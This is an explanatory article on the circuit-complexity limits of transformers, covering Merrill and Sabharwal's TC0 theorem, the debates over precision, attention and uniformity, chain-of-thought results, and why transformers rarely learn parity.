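# Criticisms and limits of William Merrill's circuit-complexity approach to transformers

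## What Merrill proved about transformers

William Merrill is a computer scientist who studies which problems a neural network could solve with ideal parameters. In 2022 Merrill, then a graduate student at New York University, and Ashish Sabharwal of the Allen Institute for AI proved a limit on transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. A transformer that must answer without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0, a fairly small class that needs only a fixed number of highly parallel steps. The result belongs to circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that ranks problems by the size and depth of the logic circuits that solve them. Most objections to the result concern how much we can learn from it about real models.

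### A single pass

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. At every position, each layer's attention heads compute weighted averages of the vectors across the sequence, giving more weight to positions that score as more relevant. A small feedforward network then combines those averages with the position's own vector to make a new one. After the last layer, the transformer converts a final vector into an answer, such as yes or no. A single pass is one run from input to answer with no intermediate text.

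The new vector at position 500 depends on the output of the layer below, at position 500 and elsewhere, but not on what the same layer is producing at position 499. A computer can therefore work on all positions of a layer at the same time, which is much of the reason transformers became dominant. As Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* explains, this lets engineers spread the training of a huge network across many processors. Older recurrent networks had to finish word 499 before starting word 500.

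The parallelism limits how much processing a transformer can do in sequence. In a transformer with 32 layers, information can pass through at most 32 layers in sequence, whether the input has fifty tokens or fifty thousand. Circuits give a way to state this limit exactly.

### Circuits, and three classes of problem

A logic circuit passes input bits through gates, without loops, to produce an output. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, while an OR gate needs only a single 1, so on the inputs 1, 1, 0 the AND gate outputs 0 and the OR gate outputs 1. A threshold gate compares the number of ones among its inputs with a fixed number. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives the example of a gate that tests for at most three ones, which outputs 0 on 110011 because that input has four. A majority gate is a threshold gate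 whose fixed number is half the number of inputs.

A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the time the circuit needs if gates at the same level work simultaneously.

Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists work with circuit families, which contain one circuit for each input length n. They classify a family by how the size and depth of its circuits grow with n. All three classes here allow polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

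- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC0 is the same with threshold gates added.
- NC1 allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, but its gates take at most two inputs each. An AND of eight bits, for instance, becomes a tree of two-input ANDs with three levels.

AC0 circuits cannot compute the majority of n bits, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. NC1 contains TC0, because a tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can do the counting that a threshold gate does. No one knows whether NC1 contains anything beyond TC0.

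### The theorem and how the proof goes

The theorem is about transformers with log precision: the numbers inside the network have a number of bits proportional to log n. That is enough to point to any position in the input, but too little to pack the whole input into one vector. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a TC0 circuit family can simulate any such transformer with a fixed number of layers. If the transformer has d layers, the circuits have depth

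$$3 + (9 + 2d_{\oplus})\,d,$$

where $d_{\oplus}$ is the depth of a threshold circuit that adds up n short numbers. That depth is itself a constant, and n appears nowhere in the formula. For a 32-layer transformer it comes to $291 + 64d_{\oplus}$ at every input length. The circuits get wider as the input grows, but not deeper.

The proof goes layer by layer and uses two tools. The first is a lookup table. A function of $c \log n$ bits has only $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit can list them all, with an AND gate for each possible input and an OR gate for each output bit. Including the NOT gates, the circuit has depth three and polynomial size, and this construction works for any such function. For example, when n is 1,024, log n is 10, and a function of two ten-bit numbers needs a table with about a million rows. The construction is impractical, but the proof only requires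 that such a circuit exist.

The other tool is addition. A sum over all n positions depends on so many bits that a table for it would need exponentially many rows, so the proof uses threshold gates instead. Complexity theorists had already shown that constant-depth threshold circuits can add n numbers of n bits each, and Merrill and Sabharwal adapted this result to the rounded arithmetic of floating-point numbers.

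Now take one attention head. At position i it computes

$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{s(h_i, h_j)}{Z_i}\, h_j, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} s(h_i, h_j),$$

where $h_j$ is the vector at position j and s is the relevance score. The circuit finds all the scores in parallel by table, at depth 3. It adds them to get $Z_i$, at depth $d_{\oplus}$. It divides and multiplies by table (3 more), adds the results over all positions ($d_{\oplus}$ again), and applies the feedforward network by table (3 more). That makes $9 + 2d_{\oplus}$ for the layer. The remaining 3 in the formula pays for turning tokens into vectors at the start. A fixed number of layers, each of constant depth, gives constant depth overall.

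The argument works whichever function the tables store, so it uses very little about transformers in particular. In *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023), David Chiang, Peter Cholak and Anand Pillay proved a stricter limit for transformers with fixed precision, and acknowledged that the earlier proof covers a much more general class of networks. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would face similar limits, which is the "tradeoff" in their title. TC0 is also not a wildly loose bound. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), transformers can compute everything in uniform TC0 if they have padding (blank tokens that give the network more room to compute) and an idealised form of attention.

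### Five cups

The theorem shows that a transformer cannot solve a problem only if the problem is outside TC0. The usual candidate resembles a shell game. Five cups, A to E, start in positions 1 to 5, and the task is to give their final arrangement after a list of swaps.

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
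| positions 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| positions 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

Cup A ends in position 4. If the same four swaps were made in reverse order, it would end in position 5, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to find where the cup ends up. This task is called swap tracking. It is a case of state tracking, which means computing the final state of a system after a sequence of updates.

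Merging the swaps in parallel is faster than following them one at a time. With four swaps, a circuit can merge the first two into a single rearrangement (position 1 goes to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 2) while merging the last two, then merge the two results. Four swaps take two rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so each merge takes a small, fixed amount of work, and the whole procedure fits in NC1.

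Swap tracking is also among the hardest problems in NC1. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that a very simple translation turns any NC1 problem into a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, and each rearrangement takes at most four swaps. If a log-precision transformer of fixed depth could solve swap tracking in a single pass at every length, then by the theorem TC0 circuits could solve it too. Through Barrington's translation, those circuits could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. So if TC0 differs from NC1, no such transformer exists.

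The bound on transformers is a theorem, but the claim that they cannot track swaps depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this separation as widely believed but unproven. Current techniques seem a long way from proving it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP that complexity theorists had long wanted. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

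Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out that a transformer's performance could also be evidence about a problem's complexity. If a transformer trained on a problem thought to lie outside TC0 generalised perfectly to harder instances, that would be a hint, though not a proof, that the problem lies in TC0 after all.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds for every possible setting of the parameters, so no amount of training data will produce a single-pass transformer that solves a problem outside TC0. It does not guarantee that training will find a solution to a problem inside TC0.

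The result also concerns only perfect answers. If the conjecture is true, any given transformer must get at least one sequence of swaps wrong at infinitely many lengths, but it could still be right on nearly all the sequences anyone would give it. Daniel Hsu, a machine learning researcher at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine, "There might be special cases of the problem that it could handle just fine."

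For any particular input length, some transformer can also solve these problems. Merrill and Sabharwal warned in the original paper that a transformer might solve them easily when the input length n is small. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) later gave a construction in which 32 layers are enough to track the state of any finite-state machine, including the five cups, over inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. These are again claims about what some setting of the parameters can do.

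The last gap matters most for chatbots. The proof covers a transformer whose first output is its final answer. It does not cover a model that generates text and reads it back before answering, as the original paper acknowledges. Merrill included this restriction when he told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that transformers are "quite weak" if "you just expect an immediate answer".

### What a chain of thought adds

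A chain of thought is the series of intermediate tokens that a model generates and reads back before it answers. How much these tokens help depends on how their number grows with input length, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out the main cases in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

A chain of thought whose length grows only like log n adds little to a transformer's power. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that it keeps the transformer within L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, which contains TC0 and may be larger. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves a tighter limit of TC0. With a fixed vocabulary, there are only polynomially many chains of that length. A circuit can therefore check in parallel, for every chain, whether each token is the one the model would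 have generated at that point, and accept if a chain that passes ends in "yes". This adds two levels of depth.

With linearly many steps, the model can track the cups by generating the current arrangement after each swap. Each step then needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap, which attention can fetch and a feedforward network can combine. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this works for every finite-state machine, and so for some of the hardest problems in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a linear chain of thought lets a transformer solve problems that it cannot solve in a single pass.

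With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P). *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It shows that T steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute, even when the network's numbers have a constant number of bits.

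These positive results assume slightly idealised networks, and they show that suitable parameters exist without showing that training finds them. The constructions can also require a lot of computation, because each step is another pass through the model. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably intractable in practice.

These gaps lead to three objections to the whole approach. The first is that the proof's assumptions are unrealistic, which readers can check against the theorem's conditions on precision, attention and uniformity. The second is that what a network can express differs from what it learns. The standard example is parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, which is well inside TC0 but which transformers rarely learn. The third is that worst-case limits at unbounded length reveal little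 about models in use. This can be tested on swap tracking by comparing the conditional impossibility result with the behaviour of trained networks.

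## Assumptions about precision, attention and uniformity

The TC0 theorem describes an idealised transformer that uses log-precision numbers and the same parameters for every input length. Earlier versions of the theorem also simplified attention. Real models differ on each point, but a difference undermines the limit only if it makes real models more powerful than the idealised one. If it makes them weaker, they still can't solve the five-cups problem, and their true limit may be lower than TC0.

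### Attention

The earliest results were for transformers with unique hard attention, in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position. Michael Hahn proved limits on such transformers in 2020, and two years later Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank showed that these transformers can solve only problems in AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that this limit holds even if the network computes with fractions of any precision, and that such a network still cannot solve some AC0 problems.

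Fixed-depth transformers with unique hard attention can't compute majority, the task of deciding whether more than half of the input bits are 1. Given the bits 1011010, a head that averages over all seven positions gets 4/7, which a feedforward network only has to compare with 1/2, whereas a head with unique hard attention reads one position and gets one bit. AC0 circuit families can simulate these hard-attention transformers, and no AC0 circuit family computes majority, so adding more heads or a fixed number of layers doesn't help.

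Merrill, Sabharwal and Noah Smith objected in 2022 that unique hard attention is too strong an assumption, because trained language models contain heads that spread their attention evenly over the input. They instead analysed saturated attention, where a head averages equally over all positions that tie for the top score, and the upper bound on what transformers can compute rose to TC0. The log-precision proof then covered soft attention, the softmax-weighted average that real transformers use, and the bound stayed at TC0.

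Soft and saturated attention are close but not identical, because softmax gives every position at least a little weight. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), if the top score leads all others by γ, the two sets of weights differ in total by at most

$$2n e^{-\gamma}.$$

Keeping this bound under 0.01 requires a lead of about 12 at a thousand tokens and about 19 at a million. A network that imitates saturated attention well on short inputs can therefore fail on long ones. Rounding can remove the difference, since a small enough weight becomes exactly zero. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved that soft attention at log precision can reproduce saturated attention exactly if a simple program is allowed to adjust the network to the input length. It is unclear whether one fixed set of parameters can do the same. This affects the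 constructions that show what transformers can do, many of which use saturated attention, but the upper limit is the same for soft and saturated attention.

### Fewer bits

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues made the most direct criticism of the theorem's arithmetic in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They wrote that the TC0 limits "may be unrealistic" for floating-point numbers. Each attention head adds up n numbers, and the proof assumes it computes the exact sum and rounds once at the end. In practice, computers round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and adds 10, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 10.4 to 10 twice and ends with 10. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 10.8, which rounds to 11.

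Constant-depth circuits for adding n numbers rely on regrouping them, so the original proof does not cover arithmetic in which regrouping can change the sum. Li and colleagues repaired the proof for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, and again found an upper bound of TC0. They left the question open for log-precision floating-point numbers with rounding at each step.

They also proved that the limit drops to AC0 if the number of bits is constant, as it is in the 16-bit and 32-bit formats of real hardware. A running total can then take only a fixed number of values. Adding the same number to two totals may make them equal but never reverses their order. A process with this property cannot count in cycles, such as alternating between odd and even, and AC0 circuits can simulate it.

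For the five cups, this result is stronger than Merrill and Sabharwal's. Parity is in NC1 but not in AC0, so those two classes are known to differ. No constant-precision transformer of fixed depth can therefore track swaps at every length, whether or not TC0 equals NC1. Lower precision never weakens an impossibility result of this kind, because the theorem already covers every precision up to log precision, and a network with fewer bits can compute fewer functions.

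A transformer model with constant precision can't spread attention evenly over long inputs, though real transformers can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this point about the fixed-precision limit of Chiang, Cholak and Pillay in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, before Li's paper appeared. Suppose attention weights have 8 bits after the binary point. The smallest positive weight is then 1/256, and anything below 1/512 rounds to zero. A head that averages over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, so once n exceeds 512, every weight is zero and the head outputs a vector of zeros, whatever the input. Floating-point formats can represent much smaller weights because they also store an exponent.

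| Number format | Longest input a head can average over |
|---|---|
| 8 fractional bits, no exponent | about 512 tokens |
| float8 | about 2,000 tokens |
| float16 | about 10⁸ tokens |
| bfloat16 | more than 10⁴⁰ tokens |

With either 16-bit format, a head can average over far longer inputs than models usually receive. In experiments, too, the AC0 picture is too pessimistic at ordinary lengths. Trained transformers can recognise strings of m a's followed by m b's and m c's, although the fixed-precision limit rules out even the version without the c's. Log precision fits this behaviour better, but it makes the result about the cups depend on a conjecture. The float8 figure is more worrying for models that do all their arithmetic in 8 bits. But many models use a short format only to store their parameters, and Svete and colleagues point out that the constructions reaching TC0 need growing precision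 only in the vectors that the network computes, not in its parameters.

### More bits

Extra precision is the more serious threat to the theorem. On paper, a transformer computes with real numbers, and the log-precision results left open whether such a network could escape TC0. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, closed most of this gap by showing that TC0 still contains every problem solvable by

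- saturated attention with no rounding at all, if the parameters are fractions and the network has no layer normalisation (a rescaling step found in most real transformers);
- soft attention with polynomially many bits, meaning up to $n^k$ bits for any fixed k;
- soft attention computed by any method, if the final output has an error of at most $2^{-\mathrm{poly}(n)}$, where poly(n) is any polynomial in n.

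For saturated attention, the proof represents each fraction as a pair of whole numbers. Putting n fractions over a common denominator multiplies the number of bits by roughly n, so L layers multiply it by about $n^L$. With two layers and a thousand tokens, that is a factor of a million. The growth is still polynomial because L is fixed, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of polynomial length.

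Soft attention requires adding n floating-point numbers that may differ greatly in size. Chiang's circuit groups them into blocks of similar size and adds each block exactly. The largest block sum determines the rounded result unless it falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In that case, the sign of the next-largest block sum determines which way to round.

Chiang, like Merrill and Sabharwal, rounds a long sum only once. Limiting the final error instead avoids the question of when to round and leads to a result about exact soft attention. If the output of an exact network always stays at least $2^{-\mathrm{poly}(n)}$ away from the boundary between yes and no, the problem it solves is in TC0. If such a network gives the same answers on hardware that rounds after every addition, the rounded network solves the same TC0 problem. Li's objection therefore matters mainly for networks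 whose answers depend on their rounding errors. Theorists build such networks on purpose. Svete and colleagues, for example, use rounding to turn small numerical differences into sharp decisions, and they caution that their upper bounds, proved for fixed-point numbers, may not hold for floating-point ones.

Chiang concedes that these levels of precision "go far beyond what is practical to compute with". This is an advantage for an impossibility result, because the result then covers any practical increase in precision.

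### Uniformity

The basic definition of a circuit family doesn't require the circuits for different input lengths to have anything in common. Suppose we number all computer programs and ask, given an input of N ones, whether program N ever halts. No algorithm can answer this for every N. But for any particular N the answer is a single bit, and some small circuit outputs that bit whatever its input. Together these circuits solve an undecidable problem, although no one could construct the family.

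Uniformity requires one simple procedure to produce all the circuits, which excludes undecidable problems. The 2022 result for saturated attention lacked this requirement, so its upper bound included some of them. Lena Strobl added the requirement in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023), using a procedure whose memory is proportional to log n, where n is the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal had already done the same for soft attention, and they later tightened the condition. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), the procedure in their new proof can determine a gate's type, or whether two gates connect, in time proportional to log n, which is about the time it takes to read a gate's number.

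The tighter condition lowers the limit on what transformers can compute, and it also yields a result that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. TC0 circuits this uniform provably cannot compute the permanent of a table of zeros and ones, which counts, for example, the ways to give each of n workers a different job that they are able to do. Merrill and Sabharwal could therefore conclude that no log-precision transformer computes the permanent in a single pass.

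Definitions of transformers can allow the same freedom. Li and colleagues allow a different network for every input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal fix the parameters once and let only the precision grow. At a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, a working group that included Merrill, Chiang and Sabharwal tried to put these choices into one framework, as Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues report in *Theory of Neural Language Models*. The group proposed describing a transformer in two parts, its architecture and its parameters. The architecture specifies precision, depth, width, type of attention and amount of padding, among other things, and any of these may change with the input length n. The parameters are a list of numbers, which may stay the same at every length or come from a procedure of limited power. For example, a network could use 10-bit numbers at a thousand tokens and 20-bit numbers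 at a million without changing its parameters. The definition also requires parameters produced for length N to work on all shorter inputs, which circuits cannot do because each accepts only one length.

This distinction matters for length generalisation, or giving correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. A trained model has one set of parameters. If no single set solves a problem at every length, training on short inputs cannot produce a model that is right on all longer ones, even if a suitable network exists for each length. The TC0 limit holds even without uniformity. Li and colleagues showed that using a separate fixed-depth network for every length, with polynomial width and log-precision fixed-point numbers, solves exactly the problems in non-uniform TC0. These networks therefore cannot solve the cups problem if the non-uniform versions of TC0 and NC1 differ.

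### How close transformers come to TC0

None of these results implies that an ordinary transformer can solve every problem in TC0. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay had already proved a tighter upper bound for fixed-precision transformers in 2023, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that log-precision transformers also cannot solve many of the problems that their own bound allows. One reason is that an attention layer makes only about n² comparisons between n tokens, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ or n¹⁰ gates.

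With enough blank tokens added to the input as padding, transformers can compute everything in uniform TC0. For example, a transformer might have to decide whether any three evenly spaced positions in a text hold the same letter. A text of 100 letters has a million ordered choices of three positions, allowing repeats. The construction in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* would append a million blank tokens and assign one choice to each. At each blank token, the transformer looks up the three letters and tests them, and another layer checks whether any test succeeded. In general, for an input of length $n$, $n^k$ blank tokens are enough to evaluate logical formulas about $k$ positions, including formulas about whether something holds in a majority of cases. Such formulas can describe everything in uniform TC0.

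With polynomial padding, most of the modeling choices theorists have argued about make no difference to what a transformer can compute. Svete and colleagues found that padded transformers of fixed depth reach exactly AC0 with constant precision and exactly TC0 with log precision, and that higher precision adds nothing. Soft and saturated attention give the same result, as does any width up to a polynomial, provided that each position has enough bits to store its own index. Relaxing uniformity makes only a slight difference. Width cannot replace precision, however, because a few numbers with log n bits each can do more than log n numbers with a few bits each. Depth also matters. A network that repeats a block of layers about log n times and has growing precision reaches TC1, which contains NC1 and therefore the five-cups problem.

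Padding on this scale is itself an idealisation. A thousand-letter text would need a billion blank tokens for the question about three positions. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* reports that practical attempts at padding have used far less and had mixed results, and its proof also relies on saturated attention and a modified form of layer normalisation. Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers of reasonable size cannot cover all of TC0 without padding, and no one has worked out the minimum padding that particular problems need. So the exact match with TC0 holds for a machine much larger than a deployed model. The impossibility result still applies to unpadded transformers, because blank tokens only add power. The padding results are best read as evidence that the TC0 limit does not depend on a convenient choice of attention or width.

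### Limits that need no conjecture

For the five cups, the weakest assumption is that TC0 and NC1 differ, which the result depends on unless precision is constant. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that no one has even ruled out that TC0 equals P (polynomial time). Long-standing assumptions of this kind are open to challenge. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain logic puzzles require exponential time. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) calls the hypothesis foundational.

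Some limits on transformers have been proved without relying on conjectures. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proved that a single layer cannot compose two functions if their domain is large compared with the layer. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first such result for several layers. Their task is a chain of L table lookups. Each answer, together with part of a query, determines where to look in the next table. The input lists the tables in reverse order, with the query at the end. In a decoder, the type of transformer behind today's chatbots, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The decoder therefore cannot determine which entries will matter when it processes the first table's tokens, and later tokens have to retrieve the information with a limited number of bits per layer.

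Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with L layers fails at this task whenever

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where H is the number of heads, d the dimension of each head and p the number of bits per number. One additional layer makes the task easy for a small network. So does a chain of thought with L steps, even if the transformer has only one layer. This makes it the first proof, free of conjectures, that a chain of thought helps multi-layer transformers.

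The bound barely constrains transformers at realistic sizes. With 16 heads of dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers, Hdp is 16,384. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem covers this network only when the input has at least $16{,}384^{256}$ tokens, a number with more than a thousand digits.

The proof gives each number of layers its own hard task, which one more layer solves, so all of these tasks lie inside TC0. It therefore does not replace the result about the cups, where tracking the swaps would be a single task that no fixed number of layers can solve. The proof also depends on tokens being unable to attend to later ones. Barcelo and colleagues report that no comparable limits have been proved for transformers without this restriction, and Chen and colleagues show that proving them would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. This gap is minor for current chatbots, because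 they are decoders, which have the restriction.

Padded transformers can compute everything in uniform TC0, so proving unconditionally that none of them tracks the cup swaps at every length would also establish the conjecture that uniform TC0 and NC1 differ.

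## Parity, a function that transformers can express but rarely learn

TC0 circuits compute parity easily by counting the 1s in the input. One threshold gate tests for at least one 1, another tests for at least two, and so on up to the input length n, all in parallel. The circuit then adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered gates. The string 1011010 has four 1s, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, meaning even. A fifth 1 would bring the total to 1, meaning odd.

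The TC0 theorem therefore leaves room for a transformer that solves parity. Such transformers exist, but training almost never produces one.

### One bit among n

In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that changing one input symbol changes the output of a soft-attention transformer by only O(1/n), or at most a constant divided by the input length. This is because attention averages over positions. The weights of a head add up to 1 across n positions, and if all relevance scores lie between −1 and 1, no position can get a weight above about 7.4/n, which is less than 1% at a thousand tokens. A flipped bit therefore has only a small effect on every other position. The feedforward networks can magnify the difference, but only by a fixed factor per layer.

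Flipping any single bit reverses the parity, so two long strings that differ by one bit have opposite answers but must produce almost the same output. A transformer could still be right every time, but the probability it assigns to the right answer would approach 50% as the strings got longer. If we also require a fixed margin between yes and no, Hahn's result implies that transformers can solve only trivial problems. According to Barcelo and colleagues, Chiang told the Dagstuhl seminar that many of the transformer variants in the literature are workarounds for this result. The result assumes softmax attention, bounded position vectors and position-wise functions that are never too steep, and it can fail without any one of the three.

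Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, accepted the tiny margin and built a two-layer transformer that gets parity right at every length. Let n be the number of tokens, including a start token at position 0, and let k be the number of ones. In the first layer, a head that averages equally over all tokens computes k/n and 1/n. Each position i also has i/n in its position vector, so the feedforward network can compute

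$$\frac{\max(0,k-i-1) - 2\max(0,k-i) + \max(0,k-i+1)}{n},$$

which is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else. The count has become a mark on one position, and the second layer only has to find out whether that position is odd or even. One of its heads gives more weight to odd positions, the other gives more to even positions, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. For even n this gives

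$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. The sign of s is the answer.

For 1011010, n is 8 and k is 4, so the mark falls on an even position. With c = 1, the network assigns "odd" a probability of 49.4%, which correctly classifies the string as even, but with low confidence. At a thousand tokens, the probability differs from 50% by less than 0.0001 percentage points. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network, and it made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 bits.

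They also found that layer normalisation can restore the confidence. It rescales a vector so that its entries have a fixed spread. If the vector is (s, −s, 0, …, 0), the result depends only on the sign of s, however small s is. Hahn's proof excludes steep functions of this kind. But software implementations add a small constant to the divisor for numerical stability, and confidence then declines with length again, though less than before.

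The entry i/n makes the position vectors depend on the input length. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence but needs a third layer. However, these networks were all designed by hand. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on parity, the transformers did not learn it, as in earlier experiments.

### Sensitivity and sharp solutions

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, looked for the cause in training. They argued that existing theory overestimates what transformers learn in some cases and underestimates it in others. The TC0 bound permits parity, which recurrent networks learn easily and transformers do not. The O(1/n) result suggests that transformers should struggle to report the first bit of a string, since that one bit decides the answer, yet they learn to do it well.

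What separates the two tasks is average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all inputs:

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{\,i : f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\},$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string x with bit i flipped. For parity of three bits, every flip changes the answer on every input, so the average is 3. For majority of three bits, no single flip changes the answer on 000 or 111. On each of the other six strings, two flips do: 110 loses its majority of ones if either 1 becomes 0. The average is 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5.

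| Function | 3 bits | 1,001 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 1,001 |
| Majority | 1.5 | about 25 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 |

Because attention dilutes each bit, a network that reacts strongly to every bit must magnify small differences somewhere. Hahn and Rofin proved that

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{Blowup}^2] \;\ge\; \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

C depends mainly on the size of the parameters, Blowup measures how much layer normalisation magnifies differences, and H is the number of heads. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n, so the parameters or the magnification must grow with n. The right-hand side does not grow for majority.

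Strong magnification makes a solution fragile. In Chiang and Cholak's network at a thousand tokens, layer normalisation turns a value of about two millionths into a confident answer, and it would magnify a small error in a parameter just as much. Hahn and Rofin proved a general version of this for networks that answer +1 or −1. If we move the parameters a tiny distance in a random direction, the average squared change in the output on long inputs is at least about $as_n(f)/n$, apart from a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. This lower bound goes to zero for majority but is 1 for parity, as large a change as if the altered network output 0 for every string. A smaller step has the same effect at longer inputs.

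Training adjusts parameters in small steps that reduce the error. Hahn and Rofin argue that training has trouble finding a parity solution because it lies in a narrow minimum, surrounded by networks that are much less sensitive and compute something else. In their experiments, the solutions for parity became sharper as training inputs got longer, while those for majority hardly changed. The theorem does not prove that training must fail, and because it concerns the limit of long inputs, it implies little about strings of eight bits.

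### Seven theories against 19 tasks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They used each of seven theories of what transformers can do to classify 19 tasks as easy or hard, then compared the classifications with the results of three kinds of experiment. The tasks include majority, parity, looking up an item in a list, binary addition, matching brackets and finding paths in graphs.

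In one experiment, they trained small four-layer transformers at a single input size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new examples of that size. In another, they tested length generalisation by training on sizes up to 32 and testing on sizes up to 256, across 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding (the method of giving the network each token's position). In the last, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off and sizes up to 128. They counted a task as easy if any model still scored at least 90% at the largest size, on a scale where guessing scores zero. For parity, this means answering 95% of examples correctly.

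The table shows how many outcomes each theory matched.

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Same size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Language models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | a program that counts earlier tokens and compares the counts | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | hard attention to earlier tokens only | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | hard attention in both directions | 12 | 8 | 8 |
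| BAPO | limited information passing from earlier to later tokens | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | threshold circuits | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | many machines exchanging limited messages | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | hard if average sensitivity grows in proportion to n | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Sensitivity scores low partly because it applies to only nine of the tasks. Most outcomes were failures, so the other scores need a baseline. Calling every task hard would have matched 11, 10 and 15 outcomes in the three experiments, which beats TC0 in all three and C-RASP on the language models. C-RASP does add information about small trained transformers. Its programs can compute majority, by comparing the number of ones with the number of zeros, but not parity. It errs mainly because it cannot look up a token by content, which real attention does well.

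The transformers failed to learn parity in all three experiments. At eight bits, with 65,536 training examples, the five runs reached between 49.7% and 59.1% accuracy on examples from their own training data. Only 256 strings of eight bits exist, so a 256-row lookup table would have been enough. AC0, star-free and C-RASP all class parity as hard because no network of the kind they model can compute it at every length. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that these theories were right for the wrong reason, and that the obstacle was optimisation. The same applies to the constant-precision limit, which excludes parity only for long enough inputs. Each run lasted only 2,048 steps, so longer training might do better.

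GPT-5 did far better when it could reason before answering. With a medium reasoning setting, it solved most tasks up to size 128, including parity. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one of the lookup tasks, though the unusual answer format probably explains the bracket failures. The improvement from reasoning fits the theory, since the limit on a single pass doesn't apply to a model that uses a chain of thought.

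### What an upper bound can explain

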